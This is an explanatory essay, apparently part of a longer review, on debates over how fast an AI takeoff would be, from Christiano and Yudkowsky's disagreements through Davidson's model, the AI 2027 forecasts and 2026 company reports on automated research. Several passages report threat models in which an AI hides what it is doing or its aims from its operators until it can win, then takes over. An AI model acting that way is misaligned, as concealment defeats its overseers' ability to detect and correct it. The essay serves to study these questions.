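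The study also helps explain why the two sides demand proof from each other. Felten and Thorstad want proponents to show that growth would accelerate, while the people who opposed Goertzel's project wanted him to show that the project was safe. Researchers cannot settle which side should bear the burden of proof by measuring AI systems.

The categories fit some people badly, however. Fisher and Severini treat Vinge as the model of a strong transformationalist who argued that the change was inevitable, but in the 1993 essay they cite, Vinge allowed that it might never happen.

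They also set aside technical questions about resources and computing limits, so their study cannot show that those questions matter less. Several disputes between the critics and their opponents had answers that did not depend on anyone's philosophy. For example, the theorem Chollet cited does not rule out broadly capable minds, and the effort needed to double a chip's capacity rose 18-fold in about four decades. Whether automated research would outpace such an increase is also a factual question, although nobody could measure the answer when most of these critics wrote.

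## Sudden or gradual takeoff, 2018 to 2025

Thorstad, Chollet and the other critics doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen at all. From 2018, a separate dispute grew among people who expected and feared one. They disagreed about whether several years of increasingly strange economic growth would come just before it, or whether the world would stay ordinary until a sudden break.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that he expected a slow takeoff. He used "fast takeoff" to mean a breakthrough within a small group, and "slow takeoff" to mean a continuous acceleration spread across a large firm or the whole economy. His terms therefore combine speed, continuity and how widely progress is spread.

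### How fast "slow" is

Christiano's test counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, notes that he expected the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. One reader thought the test was true by definition, because any year in which output doubles is part of a four-year period in which it also doubles. To rule this out, the four-year period must end before the one-year period begins.

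World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing nearly 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19% a year. If growth started at 3% and the rate doubled every year, it would reach 6%, 12%, 24%, 48% and then 96%. Output would more than double over the four years from 6% to 48%, before the first one-year doubling began. This takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test, even though the economy would go from normal growth to doubling every year in about five years.

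If the growth rate triples annually instead, to 9%, 27%, 81% and 243%, the first one-year doubling begins early in the 81% year. Output is then only about 60% higher than four years before, so this takeoff is fast. Almost anyone would call both economies explosive, but Christiano's definitions put them in different categories.

The term "slow takeoff" misled people from the start. One reader told Christiano that it suggested science fiction in which human-level robots have been walking around for decades. Another had taken it to mean that existing institutions would cope. Christiano expected neither, and wrote that the process would last only a few years and that people could easily fail to handle it unless they prepared. Most of what he called slow takeoffs would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* calls the term a misnomer and compares gradual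 progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is dangerous to ski even though it has no sudden drops.

### Worse versions come first

Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out how to build than the thing itself, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still change the world. He concluded that if many people were trying to build such an AI, somebody would build the worse version first, and the world would already be in upheaval when the better one arrived. He thought this argument had a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

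The second premise does most of the work, and it isn't true of everything. A bridge that reaches 95% of the way across a river is not 95% as useful as a finished one. Christiano went through the reasons people had given for thinking that AI might be like the bridge, and in 2021 Yudkowsky answered him point by point:

| Reason to expect a jump | Christiano, 2018 | Yudkowsky, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AI may lack one secret ingredient | Past AI applications have depended little on single insights | The first reactor did, and so did the transformer, the network design behind modern language models |
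| Past some threshold, a mind may be able to learn anything | Designers will add that ability as early as they can, while AI is still weak in other ways | Plausible, but a hundred times the computing power might then take it very far in less than five years |
| People will put powerful AI to use quickly | AI in between will take an intermediate time | Regulation causes most of the delay, and an AI that ends the world won't wait for approval |
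| AI will improve itself | An AI that is mediocre at this will come before one that is great at it | It may come only a month before, or an hour |

The last reply relies on his older claim that self-improvement either fizzles or runs away, but it identifies a real gap in Christiano's argument. Christiano needed the mediocre version to arrive years earlier, and the premise that worse versions are easier to build doesn't establish how much earlier it would arrive.

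Christiano thought the best argument against gradual takeoff was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Human brains are only about three times as large, but humans build spacecraft. If evolution had been selecting for technical ability all along, that would suggest that a small change to a mind can bring an enormous gain in ability. Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving as chimpanzees, so it left easy improvements in technical ability unused, whereas AI companies want useful machines and will take such improvements as soon as they find them. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the company hires salespeople, its sales leap, but only because it had neglected something obvious for years.

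Yudkowsky accepted that engineers have different aims from evolution, but argued that a small number of genes had turned a chimpanzee-like mind into one that could also do chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, none of which its ancestors had practised. He concluded that there are designs in which a small addition brings many abilities at once, whether evolution or engineers are searching for them. This is good evidence that such designs exist, but it doesn't show that AI researchers will reach one before less general systems have transformed the economy, which was the point they disagreed on.

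Gradual and sudden takeoffs require different preparations. In a gradual takeoff, people can test AIs slightly below human level and governments have time to react, but many companies and states share control of the outcome. In a sudden one, researchers have to work out the safety theory in advance, but a single careful project might be enough. Christiano didn't think either case was strictly easier. According to Astral Codex Ten, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

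### The conversations of 2021

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky commented on *Takeoff speeds* in a chat server as he read it, then argued with Christiano. MIRI later published transcripts of this discussion and several later ones. The two men spent much of the first discussion on whether either had understood the other.

Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world *sooner*. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous. The effect comes sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so they may expect that effect at a later date. For example, one person might expect a sudden takeoff in 2030, while another expects growth to start accelerating in 2038.

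Christiano had also described the fast view as one in which growth rises from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky said that this, too, misdescribed his view. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, with no period of 3,000% growth.

He thought economic figures would give no warning, for two reasons. The first was regulation. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the time went on getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly affect output. The second was concealment. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because they might catch it, while one that was sure of hiding everything could act. The AI's behaviour would therefore change abruptly even if its skill had grown smoothly.

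Christiano doubted that every country would block factories, robots, solar panels and data centres. But he agreed that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day changed their minds. On this point he and Yudkowsky disagreed more about what governments would do than about AI itself. If Yudkowsky was right about regulation, a takeoff could be fast by Christiano's test even if AI ability had risen steadily for twenty years.

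Yudkowsky thought his opponents had treated him ungenerously, and he was no more generous to them. He wrote a short dialogue between himself and "Simplicio", the name Galileo gave to the slow-witted defender of the old astronomy. When Simplicio has to describe a gradual takeoff concretely, Yudkowsky interrupts the dialogue and says that any answer he wrote for Simplicio would be unrealistic, because nobody on that side had offered a concrete picture. Christiano did have a concrete picture, and he described it the same evening.

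### When would AI overtake the researchers?

Christiano expected people to build bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and so on, until AI contributed as much to AI research as human researchers did. To see what happens at that point, suppose the humans do 100 units of research a year and the AI's share doubles annually:

| Year | Humans | AI | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
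| 1 | 100 | 25 | 125 | |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 20% |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 67% |

Progress speeds up noticeably around the third year but does not jump. Christiano asked why AI that takes over the research when it is about as productive as the researchers would then double its ability in ten seconds instead of a year. He thought later doublings would be shorter, perhaps six months and then three. Yudkowsky had posted the same series in 1996, so the two agreed about the later part of the curve but disagreed about how it would begin.

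Yudkowsky did not accept the measurement. He asked how anyone could graph the speed of AI research, and what "the Y-axis on that graph" would be. Christiano suggested tracking how much less computing power researchers needed each year for the same task, or how much better the results became for the same money. Yudkowsky agreed that these figures would be interesting, but not that they would reveal anything important.

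Yudkowsky and Christiano could at least measure progress in the board game Go. Yudkowsky regarded DeepMind's Go programs as a clear break in the trend, and Christiano estimated its size. Earlier programs had gained about 200 rating points a year. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken sixteen years at the earlier rate but took about five. After allowing for faster hardware and generous ratings, Christiano estimated that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the trend, up from his first estimate of about six.

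He argued that this jump was large because hardly anyone had spent money on Go before DeepMind assigned a large team to it, and neglected problems are easy to improve on. He expected companies to be spending hundreds of billions of dollars or more on AI before it became dangerous, which would leave few neglected problems. Yudkowsky replied that the money might go to the wrong places. In 1903 people were spending a great deal on transport but very little on the Wright brothers' workshop. An AI that ended the world might likewise come from an odd prototype that received little of a very rich industry's money.

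Grace's team at AI Impacts had looked for such jumps in the history of technology. They found ten large, well-supported ones in 38 trends, but they had chosen the trends partly because a jump seemed likely. The forecaster Nuño Sempere estimated the general rate of such jumps at 24%, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that for AI it might be as low as 5%. Some of the jumps were also less impressive than they looked. The German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War fired shells six times as high as any earlier human-made object, but had little military effect. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds none of the arguments for a large jump in AI convincing, but leaves the question open.

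### An engine with a part missing

A reader of the transcripts tried to explain why Yudkowsky and Christiano kept talking past each other. The reader suggested that Yudkowsky pictures AGI as a steam locomotive with an important part missing. People can push it along at 1 km/h, and once someone fits the part, it accelerates to 100 km/h. Christiano keeps asking when it will reach 20 km/h, and the answer is that it will do so when it is already accelerating to 100.

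Another reader answered that real steam engines developed gradually, as in Christiano's account. The first ones wasted most of their fuel and could only pump water. Thomas Savery, Thomas Newcomen and James Watt each improved on earlier designs, and it took a long time before an engine could move its own weight. A third reader replied on Yudkowsky's behalf that the first AGIs will be poor compared with later ones, but so were the first atomic bombs, which could still destroy a city. How much a first version can do depends on the physics of the technology, and prototypes of different technologies need not be equally weak.

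All three points are compatible. Early engines were bad but complete, so their history shows that poor versions of a working machine usually come first, but not how poor the first working AGI would be. The analogy of the missing part holds only if an almost complete AGI would be useless. Language models have since proved useful without being complete in Yudkowsky's sense, though he could reply that they are like good locomotives that still have to be pushed.

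Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, summarised Yudkowsky's view as the idea that there is a "pit of generality" among all possible minds. On this view, an AI that gets close enough to the edge is bound to fall in, meaning that it improves until it causes a catastrophe. Tallinn added that turning up the settings of a machine-learning experiment might be enough to push an AI in.

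Yudkowsky accepted the picture but separated two claims in it. He was confident that a mind well above von Neumann's level could improve itself to superintelligence. Below that level he was less sure, although he thought something duller than a human might manage it too. Whether an AI would gain ability quickly just from more computing power was another matter. He and Tallinn settled on three words for the stages:

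- On the **slide**, an AI gets better as people scale it up, and Yudkowsky made no firm prediction about how fast.
- The **edge** is the point beyond which it can improve itself all the way.
- The **fall** is what happens after that.

Tallinn thought the edge could not be perfectly sharp, because human minds seem to be right on it. In this version, Yudkowsky's firm prediction is about the fall. A long, gradual slide that many companies profit from would not contradict it, so Christiano had difficulty finding anything to bet on.

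### Looking for a bet

Christiano complained mainly that Yudkowsky kept saying events had caught the gradualists by surprise but would not say in advance what he expected. They tried making predictions about Codex, OpenAI's new program for writing code. Christiano guessed that its revenue would start below $10 million a year and roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if it stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. Coding assistants kept improving over the following years, as Christiano had expected, but Yudkowsky had not ruled that out.

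Christiano and Yudkowsky also considered betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky said such a year would fit Christiano's prediction much better than his own. But Yudkowsky could win the bet only if the world ended first, so he had little reason to take it.

They eventually found one question on which they gave different odds, whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano recorded the terms in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and said that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit. A bit is a doubling of the odds, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should trust Yudkowsky's view twice as much as Christiano's after a gold medal. Without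 one, they should favour Christiano's by 92 to 84, or only about 10%.

In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. On the stated odds, this gave Yudkowsky one bit of evidence in his favor. But Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any a system had solved. The year before, Google DeepMind's systems had finished one point short of gold, which fits Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version comes first. The medal was therefore evidence that AI had progressed faster than Christiano had expected, but hardly evidence that it had progressed in jumps.

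In 2023, Christiano continued the argument about predictions with Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how brain-like AI might behave. Christiano proposed using revenue as a test. On the slow view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, he suggested, their revenue before that point could peak anywhere from 10 million to 10 trillion dollars a year, with each of the six factors of ten equally likely.

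Revenue was then heading for about 1 billion dollars, which is two of the six steps. Reaching that level was certain under the slow view but had only a two-in-three chance under the fast view. So the odds should move towards the slow view by a factor of 1.5, and by a factor of 3 in total if revenue reached 100 billion dollars.

Byrnes objected that Christiano was attributing claims to him that he had not made. He did not count language models as early forms of AGI, so his belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about how much money they would earn. He compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which nobody faults for failing to predict the half-life of tritium. He also thought it had been obvious for decades that ordinary AI could earn a billion dollars, since translation alone was a $60 billion industry.

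Byrnes was right that nobody has to accept a forecast made on their behalf. But Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed is also a claim that weaker systems will not transform the world first, and Byrnes couldn't avoid making that second claim. Byrnes's view must become less likely as AI revenue approaches trillions of dollars, even if the first billion was no evidence against it.

### A brain in a box, or a market of services

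Byrnes was defending a version of the scenario often called "brain in a box", in which AI remains a collection of narrow tools until one project builds a machine with the full range of human abilities, and that machine soon becomes superintelligent. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, had criticised the idea in 2020. He thought it more likely that abilities would arrive unevenly, with machines far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others, so no single day would separate narrow AI from general AI.

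*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) splits the scenario into two hypotheses that people had tended to treat as one. "Sudden emergence" means that AGI will appear abruptly, and "explosive aftermath" means that progress will become extremely fast once AGI exists. Either could be true without the other. A laboratory might build a human-level mind overnight that costs more to run than a human salary and improves no faster than other software. Or AI might take thirty years to match people at everything and then improve a thousandfold in a single year. Christiano's view is roughly the second case on a shorter timescale. An argument about self-improvement supports only the explosive aftermath, so someone who expects sudden emergence needs a separate reason, such as the claim that AI, like an incomplete engine, is missing one essential part.

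Drexler had offered an alternative to the box in 2019. His *Reframing Superintelligence* described "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing set of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or checking a proof. The collection improves because some of the services develop new ones. Together they could in time do anything a superintelligent machine could do, and progress could become very fast, without requiring a single self-improving machine with its own goals.

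One objection to Drexler's picture is that customers may prefer one system that can manage a whole project to fifty services they have to coordinate. Language models fit the picture only partly. Companies sell them for many limited tasks, but the same general model performs most of those tasks, and companies increasingly let it act on its own for long periods.

An essay on the site Reducing Suffering takes a position close to Drexler's, although its writer admits to having read only two summaries of his report. The writer describes the science-fiction version of the box, in which an automaton one day "wakes up" with humanlike intelligence, and doubts that many serious thinkers believe it. The writer suggests that the reasonable question is whether narrow AI becomes general at a fairly crisp point. Yudkowsky and Byrnes think it may, but for reasons unrelated to waking up.

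### Byrnes's case for the box

In June 2025, Byrnes defended the scenario under its old name in the essay *Foom & Doom 1: "Brain in a box in a basement"*. He thinks the human brain learns by a fairly simple general method and that researchers will eventually find something similar. He expects the resulting AI, which nobody has built yet, to be far more powerful than language models and to need much less computing power.

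In the 2023 exchange he had said that language models are very good at recombining ideas people have already written down. He doubted that they could invent a new concept, notice a contradiction in their beliefs, fix it permanently and build on the result, over and over, without going wrong. A system that could do this would keep working things out indefinitely, much as AlphaZero kept improving by playing against itself.

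Byrnes used this to answer Christiano. He argued that language models were useful early because they learn by imitating people, so even a weak one produces passable text. Early versions of a system that has to work everything out for itself would do worse than the language models already on the market, so few people would pay for them or notice them. By the time such a system did anything impressive, its makers would have solved most of the problem. Byrnes guessed that reaching superintelligence would then take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, which a team of sixty could finish in six months at most. He also thought that this jump would not need recursive self-improvement, which most earlier versions of the scenario had relied on.

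This argument is the best answer to the claim that worse versions come first, because it explains why they might go unnoticed. Christiano assumed that a slightly worse system is almost as valuable, and that may well be false when a different technology already does the same jobs better. But the argument depends on a design that doesn't exist, as Yudkowsky's did in 1998. The human brain shows that some such method is possible, but it doesn't show that the step from a poor copy to a superhuman one is small.

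One objection Byrnes considered is that somebody would already have found a much better approach if one existed. This is weak, because researchers worked on AI for sixty years before anyone invented the transformer. A more serious objection is that language models may reach superintelligence first. Byrnes expected them to level off as assistants to skilled people, but conceded in 2023 that he "could totally be wrong". One of his readers, who had moved from neuroscience to machine learning, argued that a large enough network can in principle compute anything a brain computes. That is true, but training may not find the right settings in a practical amount of time.

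Later events have most strengthened the objection that language models might discover the new method themselves. In that case, systems that do much of AI research would already have changed the world before the new kind of AI was built, and Byrnes's jump would be one steep stretch in a longer acceleration. That stretch could still matter most for safety, because what people had learned about controlling language models might not apply to their successor.

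### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that people get only one try at making a superintelligence safe. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they can study an AI's failures only while it is too weak to kill them. The methods they develop on weak systems then have to work the first time on one that could kill them.

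Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, objected in a review that the book's argument depends on a sudden takeoff, which the book barely argues for. If AI improves step by step, each system closely resembles the one before, and people can correct their methods as they go. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument doesn't depend on a sudden takeoff. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that could take over if it tried, and people can't try again if it succeeds.

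Harms is right that irreversibility doesn't depend on speed. A climber without a rope eventually reaches a height from which a fall would be fatal, however slowly they climb. A gradual takeoff may even involve more than one dangerous moment. If companies release twenty systems that are each strong enough to take over, and each has a 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all twenty are safe is 36%.

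But irreversibility alone doesn't show that the one try will almost certainly fail. Yudkowsky and Soares must also assume that earlier practice is a poor guide, and Collier's objection applies to this assumption. If the last harmless AI is nearly identical to the first dangerous one, its makers have had something close to a rehearsal, and they can use the harmless AI to help check its successor. They have had much less practice if the dangerous AI comes from a new design, as Byrnes expects.

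Gradual progress does not guarantee that weaker AIs will be good practice for handling stronger ones either. Even a small gain in ability can completely change an AI's situation if it makes the AI able to win against humans. Until then it may hide its aims, like the smiley-face AI that one of Goertzel's commenters imagined. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected the operators of such an AI to conclude that their latest training had worked. So a gradual takeoff helps most if people can tell a safe system from one that is hiding its aims, and more time between versions is useful only if they spend it learning how to do that.

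## Staged forecasts of automated AI research, 2023 to 2026

In 2021, Christiano proposed graphing the speed of AI research, and Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis would measure. Since 2023, forecasters have mostly used the share of the work that AI can do. They start a stage when AI can do a fifth of all mental work, all the coding, or a research task that would take a person several days.

### From a fifth of the work to all of it

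In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a model of takeoff for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable for companies and that they could carry it out within a year if they gave it priority. The world pays roughly $50 trillion a year for human labour, so AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion. Davidson called the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary, but he thought that one success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and that AI might already be transforming the world at 50%.

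Christiano measured takeoff by actual economic growth, which regulation could slow. Davidson's test concerns what AI could do if companies adopted it, so slow approval of new vaccines would not affect the result. The drawback is that official statistics do not report the percentage of tasks AI could do.

Progress in the model depends on "effective compute", which combines three things:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software quality} \times \text{computing per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

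Davidson guessed that training an AI to do everything would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one to do 20% of tasks, although anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. He then estimated how long the world would take to cover that distance:

| What the estimate includes | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, in a simple model | 8 years |
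| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| Human investment and help from AI | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with uncertain inputs | 3 years |

Help from AI therefore removes seven of the twelve years. The median is lower still, partly because AI might automate research before it automates other work. In four-fifths of the runs, takeoff lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Davidson's own range was wider, from 0.3 to 20 years, because the model left out sudden breakthroughs and delays in deploying AI.

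Astral Codex Ten quotes a calculation by Davidson that explains why the later part goes so quickly. If 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 years of work. Suppose that by the time AGI arrives, a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million years. The computers that trained the AGI could then run 100 million copies of it. If each copy worked as well as a person, they would finish in about two weeks, which Davidson cautiously called a month. This is Solomonoff's 1985 argument with newer numbers, and it again requires many artificial researchers but no machine smarter than a person.

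But the copies might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Davidson represented this with a formula that economists use when one input can only partly replace another. In a simplified version, let $L$ be research labour, $K$ everything else that research needs, and $Y$ the resulting progress, with all three equal to 1 at the start:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

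The lower $\rho$ is, the harder it is to make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. Davidson used $-0.5$. If $K$ stays at 1, a hundred times the labour produces only 3.3 times the progress, and unlimited labour produces 4 times. If the other inputs had a weight of 10% instead of 50%, the limit would be 100 times. In the full model, $K$ also grows, because AI helps design chips and attracts more money.

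Davidson's model has dozens of inputs. Astral Codex Ten found that most changes to them moved the dates but did not prevent an explosion, although the model's own "conservative" settings did. A more basic assumption is that a large enough computer could have trained AGI with the methods of 2020. Anyone who agrees with Byrnes that AGI needs a different way of learning can accept Davidson's economics and still reject the forecast.

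Davidson worked at Open Philanthropy, where many people expected a gradual takeoff, but his median forecast was a takeoff of only three years, with superintelligence less than a year later. By 2023, people on the gradual side were predicting roughly what Goertzel had called a semi-hard takeoff.

### The milestones of AI 2027

In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the following few years. It came with several technical forecasts, which many readers missed, according to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, written by one of the group. The forecast of takeoff, by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, has four milestones:

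| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast | Speed of software progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does all the coding in AI research as well as the best engineer, and 30 times as fast | March 2027 | Assumed | 5 times | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all AI research | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
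| Superintelligent AI researcher: is far better at AI research than the best person | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence: is far better than the best person at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 times | |

The speeds measure progress in AI software relative to what people would achieve without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the computing power used for training would not grow, because better software can be used almost immediately, while better chips need factories. They also estimated a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher.

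People would need 19 years to get from the second milestone to the third. The same work takes nine months at 25 times the human pace and less than one month at 250 times. The speed rises from 25 to 250 times the human pace along the way, so the forecast of four months is about what one would expect.

In the story, AI does 118 years of human research in nine months. At a constant five times the human pace, the same work would take almost 24 years. The nine-month timeline therefore depends almost entirely on the later speeds, which Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated from surveys of researchers and from their own reasoning about how research works. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

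Kokotajlo and Lifland took bottlenecks into account. A superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. If faster coding were the only benefit, a research project would go five times as fast only if coding had taken up 81% of its time. Kokotajlo and Lifland also counted indirect benefits, such as giving more computing power to the best experiments once coding no longer delayed them.

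The forecast gave a wide range of dates for superintelligence, although people often retell it as a prediction of December 2027. Even if the superhuman coder arrived on time, the 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. The range for how long the last step would take people without AI help was 2.4 years to a million years. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo therefore thought at the time that there was about an even chance events would take longer. The retelling is understandable, since the title includes a year and a story has to give each event one date.

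### A curve with a built-in deadline

The date of the first milestone came from a separate forecast. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* describes one of its methods, which extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to do tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. This length, called the time horizon, has grown exponentially, so it is a candidate for the measure that Thorstad asked defenders of the intelligence explosion to produce.

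The forecasters also considered that the horizon might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. This was a main target of a long 2025 critique by the blogger titotal. The problem is that the horizon can become infinite in a finite time. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 50 months.

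On this curve, an AI's current ability has little effect on the forecast date. An AI with a horizon of one hour would reach tasks of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, in 27 months. One with a horizon of one second would take 43 months, only 16 months longer. If every doubling took five months, the second AI would arrive almost five years after the first. The forecast starts from METR's measurements, but it depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last.

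An infinite horizon would also be less impressive than it sounds. The philosopher Toby Ord compares the horizon to a machine's average time between failures. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) notes that a machine that never failed would score infinity on this measure, though its success rate would be only 100%. Such a machine might still be unable to do harder kinds of work that the tests didn't include.

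The group changed its forecasts in response to criticism. In a May 2025 note in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland lengthened his timelines "noticeably but not greatly" and analysed how much depended on faster-than-exponential growth. In December the group replaced the model with the one in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. A large part of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

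Another common criticism is that one slow skill can hold up a whole project. The milestone definitions partly address this, because a superhuman coder must match the best engineers even at the coding tasks that AI finds hardest. But this makes the first milestone harder to reach, so a critic can accept the speed of the takeoff and still dispute when it starts.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project checked its predictions for the previous year in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that ratio held, the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028 and superintelligence around May 2029. This adjustment only delays the scenario and doesn't test its most unusual claim, that progress will become hundreds of times faster after the first milestone.

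Scores for individual predictions also varied widely around the average. Revenue grew faster than the group had expected, but the prediction about how much AI speeds up research scored only 17%. According to a reply on Second Thoughts, this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting speed-up. A METR study published after *AI 2027* had found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. The AI Futures Project wrote that by late 2025 the speed-up was about as large as the group had thought it was at the start of that year. It added that the speed-up had grown significantly during 2025 but was hard to measure, so the low score was arguably too harsh.

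### What the companies count

AI companies now use stages as targets. The Information reported that in October 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI researchers at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced ones by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "according to our measurements" it had reached the first stage.

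By "research intern" OpenAI means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company gave several figures:

- In mid-August its agents, AI systems that work through a task by themselves, ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June they had run for less time than people worked.
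- The typical researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth.
- Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.
- High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that the 3.1 days measure how much work OpenAI hands to its agents, not how many people they could replace. Ten agents that try the same thing and fail would raise the figure as much as ten that succeed. Researchers also ran more experiments than ever in August, but OpenAI noted that it had far more computing power than in 2025.

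Anthropic reports in its own index that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Both companies assessed their own work using AI. Anthropic's models rated how much Claude had led, and an OpenAI agent judged whether other agents had succeeded.

If the 26% took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half of the work. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because work led by Claude still takes time and supervision.

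Anthropic's other statements fit a modest speed-up. In its August risk report, described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. In September it again found no sustained doubling of its pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* both attribute the limit to Claude producing code faster than people can review it.

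OpenAI reported that its agents' success rates on tasks from researchers had generally risen between January and July. In a September essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Even a clear rise in success rates would not show how much sooner the next model will be ready, which is what an intelligence explosion depends on.

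According to The Decoder, Anthropic sees three possible futures. Progress might stall, which Anthropic considers unlikely. People might keep directing the work while AI makes them far more productive, so that 100 people could do what now takes 10,000 or more. Or AI might take over its own improvement completely. Anthropic thinks it is on the second path.

Anthropic had also predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of this at about 6%, using a more precise definition of the term than Anthropic had given.

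### When the feedback sustains itself

A company can measure a large speed-up without being anywhere near an intelligence explosion. Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, has worked out what separates the two. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a number much like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

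- $a$ is how much a small gain in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way.
- $\chi$ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next system.
- $\sigma$ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress.

Suppose an improvement could make later research 6% more productive, but only half of that benefit is realized, and the next improvement is 4% harder to find. Then $R$ is 3/4, or 0.75, so each gain produces a smaller one and the effect dies away. If quicker code review raised the realized share to 80%, $R$ would rise above the threshold, to 4.8/4, or 1.2, and each gain would produce a larger one, even though the AI was no smarter.

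This number is closely related to the $k$ in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, but Burtsev divides it into parts that researchers could try to measure. The threshold has no fixed connection to human-level ability, which earlier writers often treated as the starting point.

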